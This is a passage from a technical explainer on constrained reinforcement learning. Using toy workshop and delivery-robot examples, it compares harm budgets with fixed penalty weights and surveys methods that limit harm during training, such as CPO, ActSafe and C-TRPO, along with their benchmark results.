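| 0 | wait | −33 | 1 or more |
| 4 | wait in half of episodes, return the key in the rest | −29 | 1 |
| 8 | return the key | −25 | anything from 1/90 to 1 |
| 17 | keep the key in 10% of episodes, return it in the rest | −24.9 | 1/90 |
| 100 | keep the key | −24 | 0 |

With a budget of 17, the first agent can keep the key in a tenth of episodes, which gives an expected harm of $0.1 \times 98 + 0.9 \times 8 = 17$ and an expected return of $0.1 \times (-24) + 0.9 \times (-25) = -24.9$. Always returning the key would give a harm of 8 and a return of −25. The agent therefore causes 9 more units of harm to save a tenth of a step on average, or 1/90 of a step per unit of harm.

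Proponents of a fixed weight have a fair point that setting a harm budget still trades harm against reward, and it's useful to know the rate. A designer who chooses a budget of 4 and one who chooses 17 may both feel that they have only picked a tolerable amount of harm. In effect, the first gives up a whole step to prevent the last unit of harm, and the second gives up a ninetieth of a step.

Weights and budgets don't correspond one to one, though. Every weight between 1/90 and 1 leads to the same policy, the one for a budget of 8. Every budget between 8 and 98 has the same weight, 1/90, and every budget between 0 and 8 has the weight 1. A designer who picks a weight without knowing the workshop will therefore almost certainly get one of the three pure behaviours, while one who picks a budget below 98 will almost certainly get a mixed policy.

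### What the right price leaves open

Suppose somebody works out the shadow price for the budget of 17 and trains a new agent with a fixed weight of 1/90. The three behaviours score:

- keep the key: $-24 - 98/90 \approx -25.09$
- return it: $-25 - 8/90 \approx -25.09$
- wait: $-33$

At a weight of 1/90, keeping the key, returning it and every mixture of the two earn the same weighted reward. The new agent could keep the key in every episode, do 98 units of harm and still be optimal. It could also return the key every time, which meets the budget but gives up the tenth of a step. A weight slightly above 1/90 makes the agent always return the key, and one slightly below makes it always keep it, so no weight singles out the one-in-ten mixture that is optimal under the budget of 17.

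Even when the duality gap is zero, a weight equal to the optimal multiplier may not be enough to select the best policy within the budget $d$. The designer can use that multiplier to calculate the return this policy will earn, and to narrow the search to policies that maximize return minus the multiplier times harm. To choose among them, the designer must still require that harm be at most $d$, and that it equal $d$ if the multiplier is positive.

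Szepesvári calls the belief that the right multiplier is enough "the scalarization fallacy", and gives a two-state counterexample. From the left state an agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on a second one. In the right state it can only stay, which earns 1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the second reward must average at least 0. If the agent starts on the left with probability $\beta$ and stays there with probability $p$, its averages are

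$$\text{main reward: } \beta(1-p) + (1-\beta) \qquad \text{second reward: } -\beta(1-p) + (1-\beta)$$

With $\beta = 0.8$, always moving right gives a second reward of −0.6, which breaks the limit. Always staying meets the limit and earns 0.2. The best policy that meets the limit moves right a quarter of the time and earns 0.4. With a fixed weight on the second reward, the agent always moves if the weight is below 1 and always stays if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the two actions score the same.

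Apart from ties, the example also shows that under a budget, the best behavior in one state can depend on how often agents start in another. If $\beta$ falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the best policy moves right two-thirds of the time instead of a quarter, although nothing about the left state has changed. Agents that start on the right earn a surplus on the second reward, and those that start on the left can use it up. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) uses the same two states to show that a constrained problem may have no policy that is best from every starting point. An ordinary MDP, which is what a fixed weight produces, always has such a policy. A delivery robot with a fixed weight therefore has a best action at the garden gate that doesn't depend on how often its rounds begin near a garden. With an average budget, if more rounds begin elsewhere,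 the robot crosses gardens more often on the rounds that still begin near one.

The shadow price rules out waiting in the workshop, but *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where it doesn't rule out anything. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Tossing a fair coin at every step to choose between its two options solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

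With fixed weights, time at the base is worth 1 and time at each of the two sites is worth that site's weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base at every chance and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the sites. If one weight is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent goes to that site and never leaves. If both are exactly 1, which is the correct shadow price, every place is worth the same and every possible policy is optimal, so the correct weights don't determine what the agent should do.

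### Carrying the multiplier into use

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues respond by making the multiplier part of the state, alongside things like the agent's position, instead of settling on a final value. During training, the agent practises with many multipliers and learns the best behaviour for each. Once the agent is in use, it stops learning, but the multiplier keeps changing. It goes up after a stretch in which the agent has fallen short of a requirement and down after a stretch in which it has done more than required. The agent follows the behaviour it learned for the current value.

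Suppose we apply this to the workshop with a budget of 17 and a step size of 0.0001. An episode in which the agent keeps the key is 81 units over budget, so the multiplier rises by 0.0081. An episode in which it returns the key is 9 units under, so the multiplier falls by 0.0009. The agent keeps the key whenever the multiplier is below 1/90, or about 0.0111. After the first few episodes, it settles into a cycle of keeping the key once and then returning it nine times, which produces the one-in-ten mixture even though the agent never acts at random.

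Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, an agent run this way meets its requirements in the long run with probability 1. Its average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $\eta$ is the step size and $B$ bounds how far any single step can be from a requirement. In their simulation of the base and the two sites, the agent switched between two rules, always leaving a site and always staying there. Neither rule solves the problem alone, but the agent's time at the site averaged exactly a third. In a larger version, the agent had to watch four regions for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time, and all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

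The guarantee covers the run as a whole, not any single part of it. The multiplier acts as a running total of harm relative to the budget, so nine considerate episodes offset an inconsiderate one. A second agent that is present in every episode might accept that arrangement, but if each episode involves a different agent, the one treated inconsiderately gets no benefit from the consideration shown to the other nine.

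Another, older remedy is to save the policies from many rounds of training and pick one at random for each run. The average then has the right properties. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a broad class of goals that includes harm budgets. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues object that storing a long sequence of large networks is impractical, and that averaging the networks' parameters is not the same as averaging their behaviour.

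### Drawing lots over who is harmed

A budget will often call for an agent that harms some people and spares others by chance. Szepesvári suspects that this is "just too hard to sell" in many applications. If what each visitor to a website sees is chosen at random, people will ask who is accountable for the result, whether anyone can reproduce it and how to explain it. A carefully controlled random number generator makes the result reproducible, but accountability and explanation remain problems. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

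The mixed policy can leave a particular harm without an explanation, which is more than a public relations problem. Suppose the first agent walks off with the key and the second asks why it happened this time. Under a fixed weight, the company has an answer, though perhaps a bad one, which is that the steps saved outweighed the harm at the stated rate. Under the mixed policy, keeping the key and returning it score the same at the shadow price, so no fact about the episode explains the choice, and the company can say only that it had some budget left.

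Two points weaken the objection. First, very little randomness is needed, because a finite CMDP with $n$ limits always has an optimal policy that randomises in at most $n$ states, a result that Szepesvári credits to Altman's book. With one harm budget, that is at most one state, which a company could identify and publish. Second, refusing to randomise can be less fair. The separate budgets for Ana and Ben split the damage evenly only because the robot crossed each garden on half of its rounds. Without randomising, it would have to avoid both gardens or, under the shared budget, cross Ben's every time. Where the same people are affected repeatedly, a published rota would give the same averages as randomising and let Ben know when to bring the seedlings in, though a rota is harder to arrange for strangers on a pavement.

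How much the agent loses by giving up the lottery depends on the budget. In the workshop with a budget of 17, it would always return the key and lose only a tenth of a step. With a budget of 4, it would have to wait every time, and its return would fall from −29 to −33.

Giving up lotteries also makes the problem much harder to compute. When lotteries are allowed, checking whether any policy meets a set of limits is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Without them, the check is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many problems that most researchers believe have none. Szepesvári explains this with a map of $N$ junctions. A deterministic policy picks one road out of each junction, and the agent earns 1 whenever it leaves home. If the agent gets back home every $N$ steps, its discounted total is $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, and it can only do that by visiting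 every junction exactly once on each trip. An upper and a lower limit can together force the total to that value. Checking whether any deterministic policy meets both limits therefore settles whether the map has such a tour, which is known to be an NP-hard question.

That construction needs two limits. With a single harm budget, it is easy to check whether any policy meets the budget, even without lotteries, because finding the least harmful policy is an ordinary MDP. Finding the *best* deterministic policy within the budget remains NP-hard. Suppose a robot's round passes three gardens. Crossing one of them saves 7 steps and does 12 units of damage, and crossing either of the others saves 5 steps and does 10. The budget is 20. With a lottery, the robot can start with the garden that saves the most steps per unit of damage and cross it every time, then cross one of the others on 80% of rounds,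 which saves 11 steps on average. Without a lottery, the best choice is to cross only the two 5-step gardens, which saves 10. Three gardens have only eight combinations to try, but forty have about a trillion.

The example also shows that a budget is not always equivalent to a fixed weight. No fixed weight makes the robot cross only the two 5-step gardens. Any weight low enough to make them worth crossing, below 0.5, also makes the 7-step garden worth crossing, and the total damage is then 32. At exactly 0.5, the robot still crosses the 7-step garden, and adding either of the others brings the damage to 22. The most a weighted robot can save while staying within 20 units is therefore 7 steps. Without lotteries, the frontier is a staircase with dents in it, the duality gap returns, and no weight can produce some of the best policies for a budget. The choice between a budget and a weight therefore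 matters more when a company is less willing to use lotteries.

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* proves that near-optimal deterministic policies can be found in polynomial time, a question that had been open for nearly 25 years. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies limits that must hold at every moment. Under such limits, the agent doesn't need to randomize between policies. If a mixture of policies never breaks the limit, none of the policies in it does either, so the agent can use the best one every time, though finding it is still NP-hard.

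### Whether one reward can express every goal

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that anything people mean by a goal can be well described as maximising the expected total of a single reward. If that is right, it must be possible to express a harm budget as such a reward. Szepesvári concludes that constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) really are different from ordinary ones (MDPs), and that the hypothesis is too limiting for anyone who starts with a constraint. He is less critical of the methods, since algorithms built for a single reward still work inside a loop that keeps adjusting the multiplier.

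Whether a budget and a weight are the same choice depends on what it takes to express a goal. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if the goal is only to follow one deterministic policy, some reward always makes that policy optimal. They require the reward to rank *all* policies correctly, because training on a hard problem rarely finds the best policy and the ranking affects which one it finds instead. They prove that a reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. Maximising one reward subject to a threshold on another doesn't produce such a ranking, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.

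In the workshop, returning the key is the best policy under both a budget of 8 and a weight of 0.05. The budget ranks waiting second, because keeping the key breaks the limit. The weight ranks keeping the key second, at −28.9 against −33 for waiting, so an agent trained with it that never discovers how to return the key will leave with it. A weight of 0.5 puts the three behaviours in the same order as the budget, but not mixtures of them. For example, an agent that returns the key except once in a thousand episodes averages 8.09 units of harm. This weight scores it at about −29, above waiting, while the budget ranks it below waiting because it is 0.09 over the limit. The weight's ranking seems more sensible here, since few people would want an agent to give up eight steps in every episode to avoid 0.09 units of harm.

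Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, trace the disagreement to an axiom. They list the exact conditions a set of preferences must meet for a single reward to express them. One condition is independence: if A is better than B, it should stay better when the same chance of a third outcome C is mixed into both. A cap on average harm breaks this rule. Suppose the workshop has a harm budget of 50. Always returning the key is then better than always keeping it, because always keeping it does 98 units of harm. Now suppose the agent waits in half of all episodes. Returning the key in the other half gives a return of −29 and an average harm of 4, while keeping it gives −28.5 and 49. Both are within budget, so keeping the key is now better because its return is higher. Bowling and colleagues show the same reversal in a small constrained problem.

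Supporters of fixed weights can take this as evidence that budgets are incoherent, and supporters of budgets can reply that the axiom was never meant for safety limits. The workshop example makes that reply hard to accept, because whether it is acceptable to leave the second agent without a key shouldn't depend on how often the first agent waits in other episodes. Critics of average caps make the same objection.

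Zahavy and colleagues support a weaker form of the hypothesis. They prove that for some goals no fixed reward has the right set of optimal policies, but that a reward that changes from round to round is enough if the agent's behaviour is averaged over the rounds. The reward has to change when the goal requires a mixed policy. Under any fixed reward, even one based on everything that happened in an episode, a mixture's score is the average of the scores of the policies in it, so at least one of those policies does as well as the mixture.

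A limit on harm in every episode is stricter than a limit on average harm, but it is easier to express as a reward. If the state includes the remaining budget, as in the method of Sootla and colleagues, a large enough penalty for going below zero enforces the limit in a finite problem, and the best policy never needs to choose actions at random.

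## Harm done while the agent is still learning

A harm budget applies to the final policy, and the Lagrangian method usually goes through policies that exceed the budget before reaching it. In the workshop with a budget of 8, the multiplier stays at zero until the first agent has left with the key and the 98 units of harm have been measured. Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as meeting the constraints both during and after training, which the basic method fails to do on its first batch of episodes.

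The update rule even sets a minimum for the damage. Each update raises $\lambda$ by at most $\eta$ times the amount by which harm exceeds the budget. To climb from its starting value $\lambda_0$ to the value $\lambda^*$ that enforces the limit, training must therefore run up a total excess of

$$\sum_k \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\big) \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda^* - \lambda_0}{\eta}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy in use before update $k$. In the workshop, $\lambda$ has to pass 1/90 before the agent starts returning the key. With a step size of 0.00001, that takes at least 1,111 units of excess harm, and the agent keeps the key through 13 updates. If each update uses 30 episodes, the second agent goes without its box 390 times.

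A larger step size shortens this phase (a step size of 0.001 needed one update), though it can make the multiplier overshoot later. Starting with a higher multiplier also shortens it, and starting at $\lambda^*$ brings the minimum down to zero. But a designer who knew $\lambda^*$ in advance could have trained with a fixed weight. A fixed weight applies from the first step, though it doesn't prevent harm during training either.

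### Simulated gardens and real ones

If the robot trains only in a simulator, the harm it does while learning damages no real gardens, so the company can judge it by its final policy alone.

Ray and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that most training happened in simulators, but expected that to change for systems that deal with people, because people are hard to simulate. Their examples include a program that answers questions about medical emergencies and a recommender system that could show someone psychologically harmful material. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) adds that real environments rarely match a simulator's assumptions and also change over time. A delivery robot might learn to avoid simulated runners and then meet real ones who don't step aside. If it keeps learning in the street, it may harm them while its multiplier is still too low.

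### Three ways to count the harm

Ray and colleagues measure harm during training by the cost rate, which is the total harm divided by the number of training steps. They count harm within the budget as well as harm above it because, they argue, equal harm usually means equal risk. In their experiments an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the budget is 25, so a cost rate of 0.025 means that harm per training episode was, on average, equal to the budget. They concede that a long run can have a low cost rate despite a harmful start, and that a run in which harm varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one.

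Theorists more often add up the violations:

$$\sum_{k} \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{k} \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\big)$$

In the left-hand sum, but not the right-hand one, a policy that comes in under budget offsets one that goes over. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) calls the right-hand sum the cost regret.

The table compares three training runs for the delivery robot. Each run goes through 100 policies with a harm budget of 10, and crossing the garden does 20 units of damage.

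| Expected harm of successive policies | Average harm | Violation with cancellation | Violation without cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 0, 20, 0 and so on | 10 | 0 | 500 |
| 10 every time | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 for the first ten, then 5 | 6.5 | −350 | 100 |

In the first run, half of the policies break the budget, but the violations sum to zero because policies under the budget cancel them out. The third run also breaks the budget but does the least harm overall, so counting only the amounts over the budget isn't always the best guide either.

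Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, object to letting episodes that stay under the harm budget cancel out episodes that exceed it, because driving too cautiously in one episode does not undo hitting a wall in the one before.

Guarantees that allow cancellation are relatively easy to prove. Under the plain update rule, the left-hand sum is at most $(\lambda_K - \lambda_0)/\eta$, where $\lambda_K$ is the multiplier after $K$ updates. As long as the multiplier stays bounded, so does the sum, even if harm varies widely from one policy to the next. Earlier proofs for primal-dual methods gave only this weaker kind of guarantee, and whether such a method could have a guarantee without cancellation had been an open question since 2020.

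Müller and colleagues proved that a method with a learned multiplier can keep the total violation over $K$ episodes from growing faster than $K^{0.93}$, even when episodes under the limit don't offset those over it. Their method adds a small bonus for acting at random and a small pull on the multiplier towards zero, which make the policies settle near the optimum instead of circling it. Under this bound, the average violation per episode shrinks to zero, as does the share of episodes that break the limit by more than any given amount. But halving the average at that rate takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. Müller and colleagues consider the bound pessimistic. In a simulated problem with five states, their method did much better with hand-picked settings, while the ordinary method without these additions kept breaking the limit indefinitely. The proof covers only problems small enough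 to list every state.

### What Safety Gym measured

The standard early evidence on harm during training comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues released in 2019. It has three robots (a simple one that turns and drives, a car and a four-legged "Doggo") and three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing buttons and pushing a box). Each combination has two levels of hazard density, for a total of 18 environments. The hazards include fragile vases, forbidden areas and moving "gremlins", and the layout changes every episode so that a robot can't memorise a safe route. The harm signal is 1 on any step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise.

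Ray and colleagues trained every algorithm three times in each environment, with different random seeds. They divided the results by those of PPO trained with no regard for harm, so plain PPO would score 1 in every column:

| Algorithm | Return | Final violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

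(TRPO, or trust region policy optimisation, is an older relative of PPO that puts an explicit limit on how far each update may change the policy.)

By the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian's excess over the budget was 2.6% of plain PPO's. But over the whole of training, it did about a quarter as much harm as plain PPO. Some of that harm was within the budget, but the cost rate isn't enough to determine how much.

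PPO-Lagrangian earned about three-quarters less return than plain PPO. Part of the gap comes from the Doggo robot, with which PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing, even though plain PPO learned to walk. With the two simpler robots, PPO-Lagrangian still earned only 35% to 37% of PPO's return. The results are from 2019 and used hand-tuned settings, and Ray and colleagues warn against reading them as the best each algorithm can do.

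### Why CPO's guarantee failed in practice

*Constrained Policy Optimization* introduced CPO, an algorithm designed to stay within the limit at every update. Surprisingly, its final violation in the table was more than twenty times that of PPO-Lagrangian. Joshua Achiam, first author of the CPO paper, was one of the three people who reported this failure.

CPO doesn't wait for a multiplier to build up. At each update it looks for a new policy $\pi'$ near the current policy $\pi$ by solving a small constrained problem, which *TRC* (2023) sets out. In the notation used here it is

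$$\max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}\,A_r(s,a)\right]$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}\,A_c(s,a)\right] \le d \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')\big] \le \delta$$

The averages are over the states and actions that the current policy produces. The first line estimates how much reward the new policy would gain. The first constraint requires the current policy's measured harm plus the predicted change to be within budget. The second keeps the new policy inside a "trust region" by limiting $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far its action probabilities have moved. Solving this problem also produces a penalty on harm, which CPO calculates afresh at every update. An agent that starts within the budget should therefore never have to accumulate the excess harm of $\lambda^*/\eta$.

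The guarantee allows for some error, since the prediction of harm is exact only for very small changes. If the solver finds the exact answer, the new policy's harm can exceed the budget by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. Take $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_c = 0.1$. The permitted excess is then 140, but if each step costs at most 1, the total discounted harm can't be more than 100. With these quite ordinary values, the guarantee rules out nothing.

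The version of CPO that people run is looser still, because it uses linear approximations of the reward and harm and a quadratic approximation of the policy distance, and it estimates the advantages from a limited batch of noisy experience. Ray and colleagues blamed these approximation errors for CPO's violations of the harm limit, and inferred that their environments were harder than those CPO had been tested on before. Milosevic and colleagues add that the harm constraint has no effect on the update until the policy is close to the limit, so the agent approaches the limit without slowing down, and a small estimation error then carries it across.

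Later results for CPO are mixed. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies trained with CPO on eight tasks with a limit of 25, and CPO met the limit on four. One of the four failures is doubtful, because the entries for CPO on that task are identical in every digit to those for another algorithm, P3O, which looks like a copying error.

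### Starting from a safe policy

An agent that already knows one harmless action can use it most of the time while it learns about riskier ones. Suppose the delivery company knows that going round the garden harms nobody and that a crossing can't do more than 40 units of damage. With a budget of 5, the robot can cross on one trip in eight, and its expected harm per trip is certain to stay within the budget. After enough crossings to establish that each does 20 units of damage, it can cross on one trip in four. Its expected harm is 2.5 while it is learning and never exceeds 5, but it gets only one crossing to learn from in every eight trips.

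ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, does this for problems with far more policies. It learns a model of how the world responds to actions, estimates how uncertain that model is, and keeps a set of policies that it considers safe. For each policy in the set, it calculates the highest expected harm under any model that fits the data so far. It adds a new policy if that harm for a policy already in the set, plus an allowance for how much the two policies differ, is within the budget.

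For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores its task and tries the safe policies that would teach it most. It does this because the best policy may lie outside the initial set of safe policies, and an agent that pursued reward from the start might never learn enough to reach it. This exploration delays work on the task, but As and colleagues prove that the agent needs only a finite number of episodes to find a nearly optimal policy.

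They also prove that, with high probability, no policy the agent tries during training exceeds the harm budget. The proof assumes that the agent starts with at least one safe policy, which might come from a simulator or human demonstrations. It also assumes that the world responds smoothly to actions, that its random disturbances follow a known pattern, and that the agent knows the cost function. For camera-controlled robots in Safety Gym, they use a practical version without the full guarantee, and it exceeded the limits much less often than earlier methods.

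### Treating ignorance as harm

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the pessimism to individual actions. Their agent also plans with a learned model, but adds a charge to the predicted cost of anything it has rarely tried. For small problems the charge is proportional to

$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4K|S||A|}{p}}$$

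where $n(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $K$ is the number of training episodes and $p$ is the acceptable chance of failure. With probability at least $1-p$, every policy that meets the budget with the charge included also meets it in reality, throughout training.

Ma and colleagues admit that the penalty for uncertainty can be so large that no policy qualifies. With 25 states, 4 actions, 100 episodes and $p = 0.05$, the agent would have to take an action in a state about 4,250 times before $u$ fell to 0.1. In practice they use $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ and adjust $\kappa$ by the same rule that the Lagrangian method uses for $\lambda$, so the practical version again reacts to harm that has already happened. It broke no limits in small gridworlds and substantially reduced unsafe episodes in larger tasks.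 It also needed less real experience than methods that don't learn a model, so pessimism doesn't always slow learning.

The guarantee does not cover the first step of the algorithm, in which the agent collects data with a random policy and nothing prevents it from walking through the garden.

An agent can also avoid harm by stopping. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023), the agent takes an action only if the estimated harm plus a margin for uncertainty stays below a limit that applies at every step. If no action qualifies, the agent makes an emergency stop, starts again, and receives a penalty for reaching that situation. The agents broke no limits during training on a gridworld or on Safety Gym tasks.

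This method relies on an emergency stop that works from every state and always returns the agent safely to the start. A company can pay someone to fetch a delivery robot, but a car on a motorway can't stop suddenly without endangering the driver behind. The method also assumes that the best policy stays below the limit by some margin, and that the agent can reliably bound harm it has not yet observed.

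### Beginning with a stricter budget

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) presents Simmer, a method that starts training with a harm budget well below the real one and raises it in stages. The researchers had noticed that agents with small budgets usually produced smaller bursts of harm early in training, and suspected that such agents quickly learn to avoid the most dangerous actions.

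Starting training with a tighter budget helps a Lagrangian method partly because the multiplier rises faster when the agent is further over budget. Suppose the real budget in the workshop is 50 and the step size is 0.0001. An agent that keeps the key is 48 units over budget, so the multiplier takes three updates to pass 1/90. If training starts with a budget of 8, the agent is 90 units over, and it takes only two.

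A fixed timetable can't adjust when something goes wrong, so Sootla and colleagues change the budget in response to results during training. One version uses a controller that raises the budget while harm is below the planned level and lowers it while harm is above. Another learns to choose the budget, with rewards for tightening it after a violation and loosening it after a safe period. Both versions assume that the agent can do its task under every budget on the list, including the strictest. In the workshop with a starting budget of zero, the agent could only wait its turn, and some tasks would have no solution.

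Simmer reduces violations during training, but Sootla and colleagues consider eliminating them next to impossible for an agent that learns without a model, because it will almost certainly have to visit unsafe states to find out how harmful they are.

### Trust regions that stop at the limit

C-TRPO, the algorithm of Milosevic and colleagues, changes how the trust region measures distance, so that a step towards the limit counts as longer than a step of the same size away from it. If $x$ is the current gap between harm and the budget, and $y$ is the predicted gap after the update, their preferred version adds

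$$\beta\left(y \ln\frac{y}{x} - y + x\right)$$

to the usual distance, and counts the distance as infinite if $y$ would be negative. With $\beta = 1$, going from a gap of 100 to 95 adds 0.13, while going from 10 to 5 adds 1.53. The same 5 units of extra harm use up twelve times as much of the permitted change when the agent is close to its limit. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the algorithm turns back into CPO.

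An idealised version of the method that starts within the budget never exceeds it and still converges to the best policy the budget allows. The practical version has to estimate the gaps, so it can exceed the budget, and it often starts over budget. While over budget, it only reduces harm, as *CSPO* (2026) also describes. In their experiments, Milosevic and colleagues made it continue until harm had fallen to 80% of the budget, because otherwise it could get stuck at the limit.

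One experiment compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight tasks, with five runs each. C-TRPO finished within the limit and earned about as much as the leading algorithms, with notably lower cost regret than the other high-return algorithms. TRPO-Lagrangian also finished within the limit but violated it much more during training. P3O had the lowest cost regret of all but earned less return, because it stayed far below the limit. C-TRPO therefore seems to achieve a good part of the reduction in training harm with little loss of return, although its cost regret was still above zero.

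### Penalties that act before the limit

A penalty can also be in force before the agent has broken anything. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, add a term to the objective that grows as harm approaches the budget. Its effect is the same as a weight on harm of

$$\lambda = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\tau\,(d - J_c)} & \text{if } d - J_c \ge 1/\tau^2 \\[2mm] \tau & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

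where $\tau$ is a number the designer chooses. With $\tau = 2$, the weight is 0.05 when harm is 10 units below the budget and 0.5 when it is 1 unit below. Within a quarter of a unit of the budget, or anywhere above it, the weight is 2. An agent that starts over budget therefore faces the full penalty at once, but the penalty never gets any larger, so it can't enforce a budget whose shadow price is above 2.

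Penalising harm within the budget reduces return somewhat. With a single limit, return falls short of the best achievable by at most $1/\tau$, plus a term for the bonus that Yang and colleagues add for exploring near the limit. A larger $\tau$ makes this gap smaller but leaves the agent almost unpenalised until harm is very close to the limit.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on four robots with speed limits, with each limit set at half the harm done by an unconstrained agent. The table gives the final return and harm for their method, for TRPO-Lagrangian and for IPO, an older algorithm with a similar barrier.

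| Robot and limit | TRPO-Lagrangian | IPO | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | 1,307, 259 | 1,096, 247 | 1,342, 239 |
| Walker, 333 | 2,785, 295 | 3,138, 344 | 3,572, 313 |
| Ant, 465 | 3,444, 467 | 3,966, 505 | 3,752, 449 |
| HalfCheetah, 450 | 3,303, 515 | 3,835, 476 | 3,747, 432 |

At the end of training, only the newest method met all four limits, and its returns were the highest or close to it. IPO exceeded three of the four, so a barrier on its own isn't enough. Yang and colleagues report that their agents stayed below the limit throughout training on two further navigation tasks.

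They also state that any Lagrangian method's total violation exceeds this method's by an amount that grows without bound. If the total counts only harm above the limit, this can't be true in general. In the workshop, the Lagrangian agent with a budget of 8 and a step size of 0.001 goes over budget once, by 90 units, and never again, so no other method's total violation can be more than 90 units lower.

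Sun and colleagues combine a trust region with a fixed weight $\sigma$ that applies only to harm above the budget. In the workshop with a budget of 8, any $\sigma$ above 1/90 makes the agent return the key. Even $\sigma = 50$ doesn't make it wait its turn, although a weight of 50 on all harm would. A designer can therefore set $\sigma$ high without knowing the shadow price, and Sun and colleagues found that values from 5 to 40 made little difference to their results.

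The method doesn't need a safe start, because in theory no update increases the violation. This guarantee doesn't limit how large the violation is at the start. In tests after training, the method met the limit of 25 on six of eight tasks and exceeded it on the other two, at about 30 and 31.

The same tests show how much caution can reduce return. On the two tasks where the new method went over the limit, P3O earned a return of roughly zero, while the new method earned 21 and 24. On a swimming task, CPO went over the limit and earned only 39, while the new method earned 147.

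### Zero violations without prior knowledge

No method here achieves zero violations when learning from scratch, and Müller and colleagues explain why none could. An agent that knows nothing about the costs or about where its actions lead can't know that an action is unsafe until it has tried that action, or a similar one, at least once. Ray and colleagues made the related point that algorithms learning only from fresh experience must keep encountering unsafe events to keep learning from them.

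Methods that guarantee zero violations rely on knowledge the agent has not learned for itself, in the form of a safe initial policy, a reliable emergency stop or an assumption that similar actions have similar effects. This knowledge may be easy to provide for a delivery robot. The robot can stay at the depot, and a gardener could estimate the most damage that one crossing would cause.

However, how often the robot can try a crossing depends on that upper limit. If the company can't rule out that a crossing would do 10,000 units of damage, perhaps because a child might be playing behind the hedge, a budget of 5 allows the robot to try it on one trip in 2,000.

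## Why the multiplier oscillates and what damps it

Researchers usually train for a fixed number of updates and keep the last policy. With a learned multiplier, that policy's behavior can depend on exactly when they stop.

In the workshop example, with a harm budget of 17 and a step size of 0.0001, the multiplier λ starts at 0. Each policy that keeps the key adds 0.0081 to λ, and each policy that returns it subtracts 0.0009. The first agent switches between keeping and returning the key at λ = 1/90, or about 0.0111.

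| Policy number | Multiplier | What the first agent does | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0, then 0.0081 | keeps the key | 98 |
| 3 to 8 | falls from 0.0162 to 0.0117 | returns it | 8 |
| 9 | 0.0108 | keeps the key | 98 |
| 10 to 18 | falls from 0.0189 to 0.0117 | returns it | 8 |
| 19 | 0.0108 | keeps the key | 98 |

From policy 9 onwards, the run repeats a cycle of one selfish policy followed by nine considerate ones. Average harm over a cycle is $(98 + 9 \times 8)/10 = 17$, which is exactly the budget, but the selfish policy does 98 units of harm and each considerate one does 8. The final agent therefore depends on when training stops, since policy 18 always returns the key and policy 19 never does.

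Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use this cycle by letting the multiplier keep changing after the agent is deployed. Most methods instead freeze the policy, which makes the cycle a problem.

A smaller step size doesn't stop the oscillation. With a step size of 0.00001, the multiplier eventually stays between 0.01107 and 0.01188, which looks almost settled on a graph, but harm still jumps from 8 to 98 at every tenth policy.

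### What drives the cycle

Unless it hits zero, the multiplier is a running total of past violations:
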